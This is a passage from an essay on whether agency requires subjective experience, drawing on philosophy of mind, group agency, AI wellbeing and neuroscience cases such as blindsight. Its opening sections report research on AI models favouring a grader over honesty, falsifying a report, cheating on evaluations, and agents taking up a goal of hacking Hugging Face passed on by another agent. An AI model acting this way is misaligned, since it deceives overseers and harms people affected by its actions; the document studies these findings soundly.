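This is good evidence that training made the model's honesty depend on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar pattern. But the increase was smaller and less certain on some coding tasks, and safety training might have changed the results. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as behaviour specific to particular kinds of situation, so a model may have no single objective that covers everything it does.

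Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence about newer models. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Arghal and colleagues could not get this kind of causal evidence for their decoded map.

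### Goals supplied from outside

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Levine, the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. He uses the case to answer the objection that software can't have goals because any goal belongs to its human operator. The objection works for a calculator, but these agents pursued a goal that no operator had asked for. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened.

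Each of those agents still got its goal from outside, which is the main complaint of Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) in *Critique of Agent Model*. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its abilities arise within it. In their view, genuine agency requires a system to have its own goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. A coding assistant might instead get its goal from a user's prompt, its role from a developer's prompt and its working procedure from the scaffold. Western University's *We the Doomers* likewise observes that people have always given such agents their goals, though they can now do so in ordinary language.

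Xing and colleagues think machines could have agency, and they propose a design that would break its goals into smaller ones, plan with a separately trained world model and direct its own learning. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents inherit the unpredictability of their underlying models, even when engineers add external memory. They see this as a problem because people expect the agents to keep coherent goals in changing contexts.

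A system can be an agent in the goal sense even if its goal comes from outside, because this sense of agency concerns how the system selects its actions, not who chose the objective. The chess program's objective also came from its programmer. Whether a purpose from outside can be a real one is a separate question. What counts as outside also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we treat the whole loop as the agent, the scaffold and its memory are part of the system.

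In these tests, some of the models' competence and goals came from the models themselves, not only from prompts and scaffolds. In the grid experiments, the surrounding software supplied no plan, so the model had to work out when to fetch the key. It was also drawn to the useless key, although the prompt gave that key no value. The late stage of o3 favoured the grader without being prompted to, because training had built that tendency into the network. Such internal tendencies can conflict with the goal in the prompt.

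Xing and colleagues have a stronger case about lasting goals. The same model can help one user argue for a new road and the next user argue against it. Each goal normally lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the scaffold saves it to a file and gives it back to the model later. An agent with such a scaffold can keep a goal for weeks, but the goal belongs to the model and scaffold together. Tendencies such as seeking the grader's approval are better candidates for lasting goals of the network itself, because they remain when the prompt changes, even if they affect only some kinds of task.

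## What are the arguments that agency does not require subjective experience?

Researchers did not have to decide whether o3 felt anything to find out when it would break a promise. We can study the mouse on the ice and the robot with the parcel in the same way. This is one reason many philosophers think that agency does not require experience. They also point to an imaginary being that acts like a person but feels nothing, to companies, and to accounts of what an agent must be able to do.

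### Explaining behaviour without mentioning experience

We can set out the argument from explanation like this:

- An agent's objective, world model and policy are enough to explain what it does.
- We can describe all three without mentioning experience.
- Agency does not require anything that a full explanation of it leaves out.
- Therefore, agency does not require experience.

However, an explanation can leave out something the agent depends on. We can explain why a chess program moved its rook by pointing out that the move forces checkmate. This explanation doesn't mention electricity, but the program would stop without power. We know that chess programs in general don't need electricity, because a person can carry out the same steps with pencil and paper. We can't do a similar check for experience, because nobody knows how to confirm that an agent feels nothing.

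An explanation can also refer to an experience without calling it one. Suppose we say that a cook dropped a hot pan because he was in the state that is caused by burns and makes people let go. We haven't used the word "pain", but that state may be his pain. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that if an objective and a world model already explain what an agent does, its behaviour gives us no further reason to think that it has experiences.

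Some philosophers extend the argument to the intentional sense of agency, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that the most popular theories define a belief by what it represents, by the behaviour it makes sense of, or by its causes and effects, none of which requires experience. In one example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and brings her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe this. In another, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any longing for it.

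But Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people. Any particular belief could be unfelt even if a being that never felt anything could not have beliefs, just as an election can go ahead if any one voter stays at home but not if they all do.

Some theories make feeling part of belief or desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something partly means being disposed to have certain experiences. On this view, a being with only the other dispositions would be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. Semler's objection to pleasure-based theories is that satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and a cause is separate from its effect. This works against a theory that identifies the desire with the pleasure, but not against one that identifies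 it with the disposition to feel pleasure. That disposition is separate from the pleasure, as a glass's fragility is separate from its breaking, but only a being that can feel pleasure can have it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's better objection is that someone could want to do her duty without taking any pleasure in it. They also suggest that if aliens visited Earth, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. This shows that having beliefs and desires and being conscious are separate questions, but the answers could still be connected. For example, people knew that their cups contained water long before they knew that all water contains hydrogen.

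### A being that acts like a person and feels nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes psychological concepts, which identify a mental state by its role in producing behaviour, from phenomenal concepts, which identify it by how it feels. The word "pain" can be used in either way, to mean the state that injuries cause and that makes people pull away, or to mean the feeling of hurting.

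*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) uses Chalmers's distinction between awareness and experience. Awareness includes attention, the ability to report one's own states and the deliberate control of behaviour. Chalmers calls the problems of explaining these "easy" because scientists know what kind of explanation to look for, even if finding it may take a great deal of work. The "hard" problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. For example, a person's need to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones doesn't explain why red looks like anything to her.

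Chalmers illustrates the gap with a zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and complains, but nothing hurts. The zombie suggests an argument about agency:

- We can describe a zombie without contradicting ourselves.
- A zombie pursues goals, plans and acts just as a person does.
- Therefore, experience is not part of the concept of agency.

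Someone who thinks that real action involves experience will reply that a zombie only appears to act. Against this opponent, the second premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The zombie case still helps to show that psychological concepts such as attention and control don't contain the concept of experience, but these concepts may not cover everything we mean by "agency".

We can also learn little about actual systems from the thought experiment. Suppose engineers built a machine that functioned exactly as a person does. List describes three views of how its functioning would relate to experience. On the view he roughly attributes to Dennett, once we have explained how a person functions, nothing is left to explain, so a zombie lacks nothing that people have. Other materialists accept that functioning and experience are different concepts but think that functioning necessarily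 fixes experience. For them, imagining a zombie is like imagining water without hydrogen, which people could once do without contradicting themselves. Chalmers thinks that laws of nature connect functioning with experience, so zombies could exist in a universe with different laws but not in ours.

None of these views implies that the machine is an agent without experience. Some other theories, on which experience depends on biology or physical wiring, would imply this, but being able to imagine a zombie is no reason to prefer them.

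Most agents are much simpler than people, so they might lack experience even if a perfect copy of a person could not. To find out whether they do, we need what List calls a psycho-physical bridge principle, which specifies the conditions under which a system has experience. One possible principle is that every agent has experience. Even if that were true, experience would not be part of the concept of agency.

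List rejects this generous principle because it might imply that simple robots and thermostats are conscious. Requiring a certain level of complexity would avoid that, but he thinks any particular threshold may be arbitrary, and one based on language would exclude dogs. His objection is reasonable as an appeal to common sense, but we can't use it to prove that simple robots feel nothing, because it already assumes that they don't.

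### Companies as agents

Unlike a philosophical zombie, which is hypothetical, a company could be an actual agent that has no experience of its own. The argument is that some companies hold and pursue goals, that companies are not conscious, and that agency therefore doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that companies, courts and states can be agents. They define an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that some groups really meet this definition. Economists explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as rational agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations did much the same with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. If we can't explain a group's behaviour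 without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them, just as physicists have a reason to believe in the electromagnetic fields they use in their explanations.

It might seem that a company's views are just those of most of its directors. Suppose that three directors agree that their company should open a shop only if there is enough demand and the rent is affordable:

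| | Enough demand? | Affordable rent? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on demand and rent separately and then draws its conclusion from the results, the company will open the shop, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. To understand this decision, we have to look at the company's own reasons and procedures as well as its directors' opinions. But a critic can reply that B, who doesn't want the shop, might foresee this and also vote "no" on the question of demand, and the company would then reject the shop. We can predict this only by treating the directors as agents with their own strategies.

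Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that companies really have beliefs and desires. They compare a company to a marionette, whose movements we explain by the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and we explain the filing by the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. The comparison explains how companies carry out decisions better than why they make them, because a puppeteer decides what the marionette will do, whereas the person who signs the company's lease in the shop example may have had no influence on the decision.

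List uses integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, to argue that companies are probably not conscious. According to this theory, a system's level of consciousness depends on how strongly its parts affect one another, which is measured by a number called Φ. To calculate Φ in List's simplified version, we divide the system into two parts, set one part to a random state and calculate how uncertain this makes the next state of the other. We then repeat this in the opposite direction and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division where the parts depend on each other least, adjusting for their size.

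For example, two switches that each copy the other's last position have a Φ of 2 bits, because setting either one at random leaves the other's next position completely uncertain. If two such pairs are not connected, Φ for the four switches together is zero, because neither pair affects the other.

List expects companies to have a low Φ for similar reasons. Their departments largely run themselves. If some members of a board began to act at random, the others would respond sensibly and the procedures would keep the board fairly orderly. Most information processing also happens inside people's heads, not between them. The theory also implies that when one system is part of another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Since a person's brain presumably has a higher Φ than the company, the company would not be conscious at all.

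Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, partly because it integrates so much information. List replies that Schwitzgebel uses a looser notion of integration than Φ. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because groups can in principle be integrated enough. List allows for this in science-fiction cases, so his conclusion is about existing groups.

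A bigger weakness is that List's argument relies heavily on integrated information theory, which is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that would have a very high Φ but only do mechanical arithmetic. List replies that his argument only requires a high Φ to be necessary for a high level of consciousness, not sufficient. But on global workspace theory, information is conscious when a central exchange makes it available to many specialised processes, and List admits that a company could have such an exchange. He objects that the theory doesn't explain why this information should be experienced, but it's hard to see how a high Φ explains that any better.

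If integrated information theory is correct, AI agents can be better examples than companies of agency without experience. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, notes that the theory excludes consciousness in neural networks running on conventional chips, so an AI agent on such a chip would lack experience however well it pursued its goals.

Companies are a weaker example because they have conscious members, as Semler points out. A company could have no experience of its own but still depend on its staff's experiences to pursue goals. If software replaced the staff, we would have to ask whether the software felt anything.

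### Functional accounts of agency

Another argument starts with an account of what agency consists in. If an account covers everything that matters about agency, and a system can meet each of its conditions without experience, then agency doesn't require experience. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives an account of this kind, which describes a system by a profile with five dimensions:

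- Goal-directedness: it seeks out certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without someone prompting it, and learns much of what it needs to know.
- Efficacy: it can affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning: it can pursue goals over a long period through a series of connected decisions.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which it can reflect on and accept or reject.

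A profile can separate abilities that usually occur together. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores high on every dimension except efficacy. A bacterium has some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy but no planning or intentionality. Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore cannot be ranked overall.

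None of the dimensions mentions experience, partly by design. Dung notes that in people, acting for a reason often involves either reflecting on the reason or consciously calling it to mind. He builds his account on reflection because he doesn't want it to depend on an understanding of consciousness. His reasons are practical. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so if agency depended on it, we would be as unsure about which systems are agents as we are about which are conscious. The concept of agency can also explain more if it isn't tied to another concept.

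These are good reasons for adopting the definition, but they aren't evidence that a system could score highly on all five dimensions without experience. Dung leaves open whether one could, since laws of nature might make it impossible.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) gives a functional account of agency in machines that learn. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because their training makes them sensitive to what their outputs will lead to. Supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers, does not do this, so he argues that systems trained that way are not agents. In the two-door game, a reinforcement learner can learn that listening is worth a small loss because it makes the next choice easier. A program learning to label photographs can't learn anything similar, because its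 labels don't affect which photograph comes next.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and choose the action on that basis. Dung objects that this shows only an advanced form of goal-directedness. He argues that a system must also be able to treat its reasons as its own, because otherwise the unconscious calculations that control a person's muscles might count as acting for reasons.

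In Butlin's account, reward is a training signal, not a pleasure. In slides for the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin treats it as a separate question whether systems trained this way have experiences that feel good or bad.

People who accept functional conditions for agency can still disagree about which machines are agents. In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs or desires, whether we define these as inner representations or in terms of the intentional stance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the same two kinds of theory and conclude that some agents built on language models do have beliefs and desires. Their disagreement doesn't depend on whether those systems are conscious.

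### Moral agents that feel nothing

Moral agency is a hard test case because many people think a being without feelings could not understand right and wrong. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside cause, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. A program that learned to decide which hospital patients to treat first could therefore be a moral agent without beliefs or intentions. People could correct or delete the program if it caused harm, but blaming it would make no sense.

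Semler considers such accounts highly revisionary and uses a more standard definition, in which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This requires four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being could have each of these without experience and concludes that such a being could be a moral agent.

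A being that had never felt pain could still know how pain affects people, that they try to avoid it, and that causing it is usually wrong. If one route home were quicker but would injure a bystander, this being could recognise the injury as a reason to take the other route. It could also explain its choice and apply the same reasoning to new cases, abilities that Semler counts as part of moral understanding.

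Psychopaths seem to be evidence against the view that moral agency doesn't require subjective experience. They are often good at working out what others feel but don't share those feelings, and some philosophers infer that moral agency requires sharing them. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they aren't moral agents, the reason could instead be their problems with rational self-control.

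The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies", objects more generally that a competent moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, although it need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that people already understand wrongs far from their own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, and people can understand that it's wrong to harm an octopus without knowing what its suffering is like. People who have felt only ordinary sadness don't know what depression is like either.

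These examples do not answer Véliz, because everyone in them has felt something. Someone who has tasted lemons can get some idea of an unfamiliar sour fruit, but a person who had never tasted anything might get none. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the claim is partly speculative. Semler then falls back on shifting the burden of proof to Véliz, who would have to explain what an unfeeling agent still fails to understand if it knows that pain is bad and acts accordingly.

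Whether that demand is fair depends on what moral responsibility involves. The unfeeling agent seems to qualify on theories that focus on reasons, but it may not on theories that give a central place to emotions such as guilt and resentment. The argument also has a gap, because four capacities that can each exist without experience might not be able to coexist without it. Semler uses the example of a zombie that knows it has done wrong and offers compensation to show that we can at least conceive of the combination. This fits the conclusion, which is about what kind of being is conceivable.

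### Danger and wellbeing

If agency and experience are separate, an agent might matter in some ways but not others. List and Pettit argue that an oil company should be held responsible for a spill but should have only those rights that ultimately serve people's interests. List thinks companies' lack of consciousness supports this difference in treatment. Semler argues that an unfeeling moral agent would be unsuitable for some roles in the moral community, even if it could be responsible for its actions.

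VanRullen argues that AI would not become an existential threat simply by becoming conscious, because the danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who imagines analysing a program and finding that it will destroy humanity; learning that the program also produces consciousness would not change the prediction. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which is about intelligence and goals, not experience.

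VanRullen also imagines a magic wand that makes an AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. He suggests that using it on a then-current system would produce a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, which would pose little threat. That comparison is now outdated, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a very capable system with dangerous goals would be dangerous even before the wand made it conscious.

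The main reply is that consciousness might affect a system's other properties. VanRullen discusses two ways this could happen. First, a conscious AI might feel empathy for people and be less willing to harm them, which would make it safer. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued on these grounds that machines without consciousness are sociopaths. But consciousness did not stop people from building nuclear weapons. Second, some advanced abilities might require consciousness. Developers who wanted those abilities would then have to build conscious systems, perhaps without realising it, and the most dangerous systems would all be conscious.

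Russell's example does not rule out either possibility, because it starts with a program whose effects we already know. If we didn't know what a system would do, learning that it was conscious might help us predict its behaviour. VanRullen's conclusion is easiest to defend as a claim about priorities, because researchers can measure capabilities and test goals now but have no reliable test for consciousness.

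Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that an agent's life could go well or badly for it even if it felt nothing. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A language model does each agent's reasoning, and text files record what the agent has observed and what it wants. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

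One version of their argument is:

- An agent can have desires without having experiences.
- It is good for an agent to get what it wants.
- Anything that can have something good for it in this way has wellbeing.
- Therefore, an agent could have wellbeing without having experiences.

The second premise comes from desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think are perhaps the most popular kind. They could also support it with theories on which knowledge and achievement are good in themselves. One reason to accept such theories is that many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, because their desires about the real world would go unsatisfied.

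Opponents reply that nothing can be good or bad for a being unless it is conscious. The experience machine thought experiment shows only that experience isn't all that matters to conscious people, so it doesn't refute this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore imagine giving a zombie one unchanging experience, a plain white visual field. Adding this experience doesn't seem to make the zombie's satisfied desires any more valuable to it, and neither does adding constant mild pleasure unrelated to anything it did. They conclude that consciousness isn't an extra condition for wellbeing.

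A critic can accept both judgements and say that the experience has to be connected with what the agent wants. The philosopher Eden Lin has proposed that only special kinds of desire and knowledge contribute to wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this ad hoc, but an example from Warren Quinn gives an independent reason to think that some desires don't count. Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, without finding anything attractive about it. Turning on more radios doesn't seem to make his life better.

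Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to reach its basic goals. But if having radios on is one of the man's basic goals, careful planning to reach more radios would count as attraction. Feeling would naturally explain what is missing, although there might be a functional explanation instead.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the concept of wellbeing helps beings with different interests to cooperate, and that people could cooperate with a zombie as easily as with anyone else. The same is true of companies, and the two philosophers avoid attributing wellbeing to companies only by denying that companies have real desires. They don't claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing, but they think the possibility is serious enough to call for extreme caution.

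If wellbeing doesn't require experience, what an agent wants matters a great deal, and we may not be able to tell this from its behaviour. We can read the two-door machine as seeking the prize or as avoiding it, so we couldn't tell whether finding the prize was good for it. This problem doesn't seem to arise for the agents in Smallville, because a file lists their goals, but we would still have to check that the rest of the system pursues those goals.

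## What do humans and other organisms show about acting without awareness?

Zombies and unfeeling moral agents exist only in thought experiments. Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for real cases of action without awareness, mostly in people with brain damage who respond to things they say they can't see. To count as agency, the behaviour must also be goal-directed, and experiments on rats provide a good test of whether it is.

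### Does the rat still want the food?

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or only because pressing there has been rewarded before. To distinguish these possibilities, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the first food and others an aversion to the second. Lithium chloride injections produced the aversion by making the rats ill after eating (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

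When the rats could next press the lever, it produced nothing, so they could not learn from pressing that it now led to something nasty. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to a food they had not worked for. The two aversions were about equally strong, so having been ill doesn't explain the difference. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

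A rat that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal performs a habit without having the goal in memory, and actions can turn into habits with practice. The distinction is harder to test in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments in which giving people more training failed to produce habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if someone still quite likes a snack that was supposed to have lost its appeal, she will keep working for it, and the experimenter may wrongly call this a habit.

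The devaluation test resembles the experiments that move the mouse's cheese, but it changes the value of the outcome instead of how to get it. The test requires no information about conscious experience. It doesn't separate conscious from unconscious behaviour either, since someone who drives to her old office out of habit is still conscious of the road.

Experience might still help to set the rat's goals. In earlier studies by Balleine and Dickinson, rats fell ill once after drinking sugar solution. They later pressed a lever less for it only if they had tasted it again since the illness. Robert Rescorla found that the illness had an effect even without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues therefore trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After the illness, the rats cut back on the second action whether or not they had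 tasted the sugar again, but cut back on the first only if they had. Perhaps a rat has to find the sugar disgusting before it stops planning to get it. But the results show only that contact with the food matters, and a robot could also be built to revise a stored value on contact.

### Seeing, guessing and walking round boxes

GY, the most studied patient with blindsight, lost nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. Phillips recounts in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that GY says he has lost all vision to his right, yet in some experiments he has judged the direction of movement there almost perfectly.

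Another patient, TN, had two strokes 36 days apart that destroyed the visual cortex on both sides. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* reports that he uses a cane and noticed none of the white circles that researchers showed him at 64 positions on a screen. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) reports that he could still walk down a long corridor and steer around obstacles. Yong (2008), in *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness*, adds that the obstacles were boxes, bins and tripods, and that TN hit none of them, although he had no cane or guide. The researchers doubted that he was using echoes, because neither he nor the experimenter behind him made enough noise.

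TN's walk is evidence against the common view that people with blindsight have to be made to guess before they use what they can't consciously see. Marcel's thirsty patient, who ignores a glass of water, is a poor example of that view. Phillips points out that blindsight does not let patients recognise shapes, so they couldn't tell that a glass was there.

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision so weak and strange that patients hesitate to call it seeing. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to say "yes", so it can explain how a single weak signal could produce both the patients' denials and their good guesses. Suppose a spot of light raises the average strength of a noisy visual signal by one standard deviation. An unbiased observer says "yes" whenever the signal is above the midpoint between its averages with and without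 the spot. In one experiment, the patient GY's threshold was about 1.87 standard deviations above that midpoint. An observer with this threshold would report only 9% of the spots. But if the spot appeared in one of two time intervals and the observer had to say which, he could choose the interval with the stronger signal and be right 76% of the time.

GY's answers depend on the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to press a button if he saw something, and he hardly ever pressed for stimuli on his blind side. When they asked him to press if he was aware of something, he pressed for stimuli across large parts of that side. He has compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background".

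Whether a patient appears to have blindsight can also depend on which answers the experiment allows. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, by Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), patient GR showed typical blindsight in the first two experiments. When she used a four-point scale that included "weak experience", her above-chance accuracy seemed to go with vague but conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) made a similar comparison with patient SL in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, and Phillips takes the result as further support. However, Michel and Lau point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that SL reported awareness more than half the time in tasks where she was only guessing. She may have been aware that something was there without being aware of the features she had to judge.

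Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from an experiment that made stimuli fainter on GY's good side until he performed equally well on both sides. He reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he was not simply being more cautious there. But his bets on that side were less closely related to whether he was right.

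Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can recognise a red light by its position as reliably as other drivers recognise it by its colour. If GY's experiences on the blind side have no colour or shape, he might apply a stricter standard before calling them visual. Michel and Lau object that GY's reports of awareness also vary within the blind side, for example with contrast or location, in ways his performance does not. They think Phillips needs to say what differs in these cases besides the reports.

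They also suggest that the strict threshold could be part of perception. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't constantly have faint hallucinations of elephants. Perhaps a signal has to reach a certain strength before it produces any experience, even though the brain can use weaker ones. GY would then be right to say that he sees nothing. We can't determine from signal detection theory alone whether his threshold applies to experience or to reporting. The studies are therefore strong evidence that people can have an ability without reporting awareness, but weaker evidence that they can have it without experience.

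Another experiment shows that GY used the information inflexibly. A striped square appeared in the upper or lower part of his blind side. When experimenters asked where it was, he was right 64% of the time at high contrast. When they asked him to choose the place where it was not, he still chose its location 62% of the time. Phillips suggests that GY followed the stronger signal unless he was sure he had seen something. Whether or not he had some experience of the square, he could not use the information to avoid its location when asked to.

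### Posting a card

D.F. has a different problem, because carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged the part of her brain that recognises shapes. She still sees colours and textures. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes an experiment with a slot set at different angles. D.F.'s reports of the angle had little or no relation to the real one, but she had no difficulty posting a card through the slot, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as it moved. She couldn't match the angle with a card when she had to keep her arm still.

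She also opened her finger and thumb by the right amount when reaching for blocks whose widths she could not tell apart. R.V., a patient with different brain damage, had the opposite problem. She could distinguish irregular objects by sight but put her fingers in the wrong places when grasping them, so they often slipped. Milner and the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale explain these cases with two pathways in the brain. The ventral stream supports recognition, memory and conscious perception, while the dorsal stream guides movements as they happen.

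The division between perception and action may not be so simple. *Sharing the World* cites work by Thomas Schenk in which D.F. did well on a purely perceptual task, judging which dot was nearer to her finger, but badly when she had to judge which dot was nearer to a cross. Her difficulty may therefore lie in relating objects to one another rather than in perception as opposed to action. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* also reports some damage to her dorsal stream. But Schenk's results don't change the fact that she posted the card accurately at angles she couldn't report.

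Her skill has limits. When she had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and most of her errors were close to 90 degrees. She could apparently line up one edge but not combine two edges into a shape. In all these tasks, she knew that she was posting something, so she was aware of the goal but not of a detail that guided her hand.

### Can people pursue a goal without knowing it?

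In a 2001 study of goal priming, the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues reported that people did better on a demanding task after exposure to words such as "strive" and "attain". They concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well. In a 2010 review, *The Unconscious Will*, Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts argued that a cue can activate a goal, and that positive feelings linked to the goal can then motivate people to pursue it, all without their awareness.

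The evidence has replicated poorly. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated Bargh's procedure with 98 people and found no effect, with the averages pointing in the opposite direction. Bargh had reported a larger effect after a five-minute delay, so they added that delay in a second experiment with 66 people and again found no effect.

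Bargh reported that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with automatic timing and found no difference. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. The effect appeared only when experimenters expected the primed participants to be slow. Doyen and colleagues concluded that priming and the experimenters' expectations both played a part, so their results don't rule out priming. But *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* gives reasons to distrust positive results from outside the laboratory too. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and many are too small to detect one reliably.

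Even a successful replication would show less than the phrase "unconscious goal pursuit" suggests. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* notes that a prime can be plainly visible as long as the person doesn't notice its influence. The people in Bargh's experiment knew what task they were doing, and would have been unaware only of why they were trying harder. Such a result would support the more modest claim that people sometimes overlook what affects their behaviour. People can also pursue a familiar goal without thinking about it, as Davidson's cook does when he adds spice.

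### Steering without a nervous system

A bacterium such as *E. coli* has no nervous system but can find food by chemotaxis, movement in response to a chemical. It swims more or less straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. *Smart Swarms of Bacteria-Inspired Agents with Performance Adaptable Interactions* explains that it tumbles less often when it is following a gradient. Suppose it makes equal numbers of runs towards and away from the food, lasting on average three seconds and one second respectively. It then spends three quarters of its swimming time heading towards the food, without ever choosing a direction. To adjust how often it tumbles, it has to compare the current concentration with that of a moment ago, so it needs a simple kind of memory.

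A bacterium performing chemotaxis fits the goal sense of agency about as well as a thermostat does. Some biologists also require an agent to act by its own norms, one of the conditions that *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* summarises. Whether a bacterium meets this condition depends partly on how chemotaxis works. If a fixed circuit makes it swim towards a chemical regardless of the cell's state, the norm seems to come from evolution, much as a thermostat's norm comes from its designer.

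Researchers had mostly studied chemotaxis as if it did not depend on the cell's metabolism. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) cite evidence that in many cases it does, and they simulate a very simple cell that uses its metabolism to steer. Such a cell could stop seeking a chemical that no longer benefited it, which looks like passing the devaluation test. But the cell would be responding to its present condition, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats responded to the value of a food that was not there.

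*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* attributes a primitive form of decision-making to bacteria but ranks it below that of animals, which can choose between options more flexibly. Bacteria would be clear examples of goal-directed systems without experience if experience requires a nervous system, but no experiment on chemotaxis can establish that it does.

### Acting on what is no longer there

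Planning requires an agent to act on things that are out of sight, but D.F.'s unaware control fails soon after an object disappears. When she had to wait two seconds after a block disappeared before pretending to pick it up, her grip no longer matched its size. Healthy people still adjusted their grip after 30 seconds. Milner infers that delayed movements rely on a stored representation from the ventral stream. In healthy people, magnetic stimulation of that stream disrupted delayed grasping but not immediate grasping. The stored representation need not be conscious, since people remember many things they aren't thinking about, but it comes from the pathway that Milner links to conscious perception.

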